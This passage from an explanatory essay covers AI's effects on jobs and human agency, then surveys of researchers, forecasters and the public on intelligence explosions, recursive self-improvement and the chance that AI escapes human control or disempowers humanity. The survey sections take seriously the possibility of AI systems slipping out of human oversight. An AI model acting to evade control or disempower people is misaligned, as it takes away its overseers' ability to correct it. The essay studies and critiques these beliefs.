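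Jobs exposed to AI had also boomed during the pandemic. Relative to the least exposed jobs, they fell about 30 points from their 2020 peak, but roughly 13 of those points only reversed the boom. The payroll sample also has too many large firms. From 2022 to 2024, the gap was about 13 points in the payroll data but about 2 points, and possibly zero, in a national survey. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge these problems and do not claim to have shown that AI caused the decline.

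A policy brief from SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, reports that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young people in Britain and the United States, beginning in 2022. ChatGPT was released on November 30 of that year, so any decline that started earlier in 2022 must have had another cause.

The results do fit Brynjolfsson's distinction between imitation and augmentation. Young people's employment fell most in occupations where people mainly used Claude to do tasks for them. In occupations where people mainly used Claude to help them with tasks, there was no similar decline, and employment of workers over 40 was slightly higher. This comparison relies on a rough classification of conversations from Anthropic's Economic Index.

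So far, the evidence is against large-scale redundancy, but it moderately suggests trouble for beginners. That trouble could affect human agency later. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to supervise machines, and experienced supervisors generally start as beginners. If companies stop hiring 23-year-old programmers, it is not clear who will be able to check the machines' code in 20 years.

### Purpose and agency without work

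Restrepo worries that people would lose the sense that their efforts mattered to others if the economy no longer depended on their work. In *Deep Utopia*, which assumes that everything else has gone well, Bostrom extends this worry to free time. People would not need to go to the gym if a pill kept them fit, or to shop if a machine could predict what they would like better than they could.

Bostrom does not think life would be empty, because people could still enjoy themselves, have rich experiences and do things for their own sake. They could also give themselves artificial purposes. A golfer could carry the ball to the hole, but she has decided that it counts only if she gets it there with a club. No machine can achieve that goal for her, because the goal includes her doing it herself. Other people provide purposes too. A bride who wants her father at her wedding does not want a better-behaved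 robot in his place, so she would miss him even if the economy did not need him.

People could therefore keep much of their agency even if machines made their work unnecessary. Someone training for a marathon forms an intention, plans her training, keeps to the plan on wet mornings, and may wonder afterwards whether it was worth it. These are the four parts of agency in Bandura's account, and she exercises them even though no one needs her to run. A town could also exercise agency collectively, for example by keeping human teachers in its school because residents prefer them.

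People could keep machines out of a race or a school only if they still had some control over land and law. Runners need a road, and a town needs a school building and the right to decide how its children learn. Restrepo suggests treating computing power as a public resource and sharing the income from it, which would help people afford such choices. To protect those choices, voters would also need a government that still obeyed election results when it no longer needed their taxes, labour or consent. They would find it much easier to secure such a government while it still needed all three.

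## What researchers, forecasters and the public believe

Most of the writers quoted so far wrote about the singularity because they already had strong opinions about it. Surveys also reach people who have never published an opinion, so they better show how common each belief is. They cannot show whether a belief is right, and small changes in the wording of a question can change the answers greatly.

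### Researchers and the intelligence explosion

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It shows some of them an argument that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, improvements in AI will speed up technological progress, including progress in AI itself, and that this feedback could make progress more than ten times faster in less than five years. It then asks how likely the argument is to be "broadly correct". The median answer was an even chance (41–60%) in both 2022 and 2023, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, and it was the same in 2016.

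A researcher who gives the argument an even chance of being correct may think an intelligence explosion is less likely than that. The argument's premise is that AI already does nearly all research, and its conclusion is only that the feedback "could" cause the acceleration. Someone who thought AI would never do that much research could still call the argument correct. The argument is also about the speed of technological progress, so a researcher could accept it without expecting superintelligence.

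Two companion questions concerned what would happen once machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. In 2023, the median researcher gave a 20% chance that technological progress would be dramatically faster two years after that point, and an 80% chance after 30 years. For AI that was vastly better than people at every profession, the chances were 10% after two years and 60% after 30. The typical researcher therefore thought machines would probably far surpass people, but over decades. Grace and colleagues conclude that the median participant did not expect an intelligence explosion but took the possibility seriously.

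Researchers disagreed much more than the median suggests. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that in 2016 only 21% of respondents thought the argument had about an even chance of being correct, while half thought it less likely and 29% thought it more likely. The samples are also smaller than the surveys' totals suggest. AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023 but put this question to a random subset, and only 299 answered it, according to the survey's 2024 preprint.

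AI Impacts collected answers for the newest edition of its survey in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results, covers the risks of AI and when machines might outperform people, but not the explosion argument. Even these answers are dated, because the researchers gave them before Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, when hardly any AI agent could finish a task that took a skilled person an hour.

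For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. The researchers came from universities and from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks of AI. Most expected AI to develop gradually from an assistant or tool into an autonomous developer of AI, but they disagreed about what would happen next. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies.

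Company researchers may be less sceptical because they have seen systems that outsiders have not. They may also have joined those companies because they expected rapid progress, and many own shares that would gain value from it. Twenty-five interviews are not enough to distinguish these explanations. People can also call something a severe risk without expecting it to happen, just as they insure their houses against fires they do not expect.

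A poll from October 2026 is newer still but less reliable. The news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers about recursive self-improvement, which it described as a system helping to create a better version of itself that can continue the process with little human involvement. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 26% said this already existed, another 21% expected it within two years, and 3% said it would never happen. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about eight points on the first figure. The definition is also loose enough to include the Darwin Gödel Machine, so the 27 people who said self-improvement already existed may not have thought an intelligence explosion had begun.

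### Forecasters

AI researchers know the technology but have no special training in prediction, so the Forecasting Research Institute puts the same questions to AI experts and to superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports answers from April and May 2026 about artificial general intelligence, defined as AI that outperforms nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI existed. If it arrived by then, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

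Some forecasters expect events to move far faster. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, titled its November 2026 update "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", as cited in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026).

The institute has warned that its experts may be too cautious. In late 2025, it asked them about the kind of progress that could lead to an explosion of AI capabilities, including the best score any AI system would reach on a set of very hard programming problems. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* says that the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress, and that the institute had earlier found the same for three other benchmarks.

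This is a good reason to think that 2050 could be too late as well as too early. But a reader commenting on the institute's post pointed out that the 33% was five problems out of 15, and that earlier models had together solved three of the 15, though none had solved more than one. The reader concluded that the gain in overall ability may be smaller than the scores suggest. Experts could also be more wrong about benchmarks than about whether AI can take over research, which depends on the judgment that agents lacked in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues.

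The experts on the institute's panel estimated that 23% of the panel would say in 2030 that AI progress had matched the "rapid" scenario. The institute's report originally seemed to give this figure as the chance of rapid progress by 2030. But an expert who was certain that progress would be moderate, and who expected 23% of her colleagues to call it rapid, would also have answered 23%. The institute corrected the wording after a reader pointed this out, according to a discussion of *Introducing LEAP*.

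### Whether researchers expect people to lose control

AI Impacts also asks researchers how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. In December 2024, the median answer was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier. Portfolio reports that 51% of those who answered some version of the question gave at least a 10% chance, and 26% gave at least 25%.

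The question combines two outcomes that matter differently for human agency. A researcher who answers 10% may fear that machines will kill everyone, or that people will live comfortably under machines they cannot overrule. These figures therefore don't measure how many researchers accept the power claim by itself.

The wording of the question also affects the answers. In 2023, AI Impacts tried several versions on different researchers, and the share who gave at least a 10% chance ranged from 38% to 51%. Wording changed the estimates of dates much more. Researchers who were asked for the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task put it 17 years away, while those who were asked for the probability for particular years put it 34 years away. In 2024, the expected date was 2042 for all tasks but 2098 for all occupations, although an occupation is more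 or less a collection of tasks.

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, object to asking researchers for probabilities at all. They argue that doing so treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain and varied their opinions are. In the summer of 2024, they instead asked AI researchers an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Of the 3,718 who answered, 10.6% mentioned malicious use, the most common worry, while 4.0% mentioned the problem of aligning or controlling AI, 3.4% existential risk, and 1.0% human disempowerment.

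The two surveys are compatible, since a researcher might give a 10% chance of catastrophe but worry more about fraud, which is already happening. Still, someone who firmly believed there was a one-in-ten chance of losing everything would surely mention it more often than this. Many of the percentages may be answers researchers gave because they were asked for a number, rather than beliefs that affect how they think about their work. However, a question about what worries people "most" doesn't capture their other concerns.

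The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050. Three mathematics professors put the risk at 60–80%, others thought it was low, and a third group said too little was known to estimate it, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*. A median estimate excludes the third group, though their answer may be the most defensible.

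O'Donovan and colleagues also found that 51% of researchers agreed that artificial general intelligence was inevitable, while 24% disagreed. Those who considered it inevitable were more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. This fits O'Sullivan's argument about inevitability, but enthusiasm for AI could equally explain both answers.

### Who answers

Most researchers invited to take these surveys don't take part. In 2024, AI Impacts sent invitations to nearly 20,000 addresses, and about a tenth of the recipients replied. If 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, the true share among everyone invited could in principle be anywhere from about 5% to 95%. The real error is probably much smaller. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues found that most groups of researchers had responded at similar rates. But AI Impacts doesn't know the opinions of people who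 did not reply, so it could not check whether researchers with different opinions responded at different rates.

The survey samples could be biased in either direction. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) argues, in discussing an earlier survey, that people who answer questions about when human-level AI will arrive probably took the idea seriously to begin with. However, AI Impacts finds its participants through academic publications, and the leading AI companies now publish less, so its sample probably includes too few company researchers, who were the less sceptical group in the interviews by Field and colleagues. O'Donovan and colleagues had a response rate of 7.6%, and more than three-quarters of their respondents worked in universities or research organizations.

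### Experts on control of everyday decisions

For *The Future of Human Agency* (2023), Pew Research Center and Elon University asked experts whether, by 2035, AI systems would be designed so that people could "easily be in control" of most technology-aided decisions relevant to their lives. Of the 540 who responded, 56% said no.

This was a canvassing of invited experts, not a random sample, and Pew Research Center says the results represent only the people who took part. The participants included business leaders and activists as well as researchers. They answered between late June and early August 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, so the results are weak evidence of what experts think of today's AI agents.

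One respondent noted in a blog post, also called *The Future of Human Agency* (2023), that the question has several possible meanings, such as whether any technology will let people stay in control or whether most technology will. The respondent expected such technology to exist but doubted that people would be using it. The post's example was a credit agency that decides whether someone can buy an expensive item on credit, where the customer has lost control to a company rather than to a machine. Many of the 56% may have had similar cases in mind. If so, their answers were complaints about institutions rather than predictions about superintelligence.

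Between December 2024 and February 2025, Elon's Imagining the Digital Future Center held another canvassing, which it again described as nonscientific, on what it would mean to be human in 2035. In a separate Elon poll of 1,005 Americans, more than half expected AI to do more harm than good to core human capacities over the next ten years. According to The Center Square's *Elon poll*, these capacities include people's sense of individual agency, willingness to think deeply and confidence in their own abilities. The poll measured people's expectations about their abilities, which may differ from what experiments on doctors and students would find.

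### The public

In October 2025, YouGov polled 1,770 American adults about AI for Yahoo News. The sample was nationally representative, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). Among respondents, 63% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would become too advanced for humans to control, and 53% thought the same about AI destroying humanity.

Unlike the AI Impacts question, YouGov's poll asked about these outcomes separately, and its results imply that at least 10% of respondents must have thought a loss of control likely without thinking extinction likely. However, respondents might have chosen "somewhat likely" whether they thought the chance was one in five or two in three. The fear also did not stop people from using AI, as 85% of those who had tried chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful.

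The Future of Life Institute, which Aguirre heads, asked 2,000 American adults about superhuman AI in autumn 2025. It reported that 64% thought nobody should develop it, either ever or until it was proven safe and controllable. The institute campaigns for this position. That figure combines people who would accept superhuman AI under the right conditions with people who would never accept it.

NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* cites an even larger majority from the AI Policy Institute, a think tank, which found that 83% of Americans favoured regulating AI or slowing its development. That figure would include anyone who only wants labels on AI-generated pictures. More informatively, the institute also found that 65% thought American companies should limit their pace even if China would not agree to do the same. Vinge expected competition to prevent this kind of restraint. Most Americans seem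 willing to accept the risk of falling behind, at least when polled, though NDTV gives neither the date nor the sample size.

### Declarations

Thousands of people have also signed public demands about AI. The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in AI. An open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, followed in July 2026, two months before Amodei's essay on slowing down.

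The number of signatures on declarations like these does not show what share of researchers agree, because nobody counts the people who read them and decide not to sign. A signature also does not show how likely the signatory thinks an intelligence explosion is. Someone who put the chance of losing control of a superintelligence at only 2% might sign the 2025 statement because so much was at stake. Others might think the chance was 90% and still refuse to sign because a ban seemed impossible to enforce.
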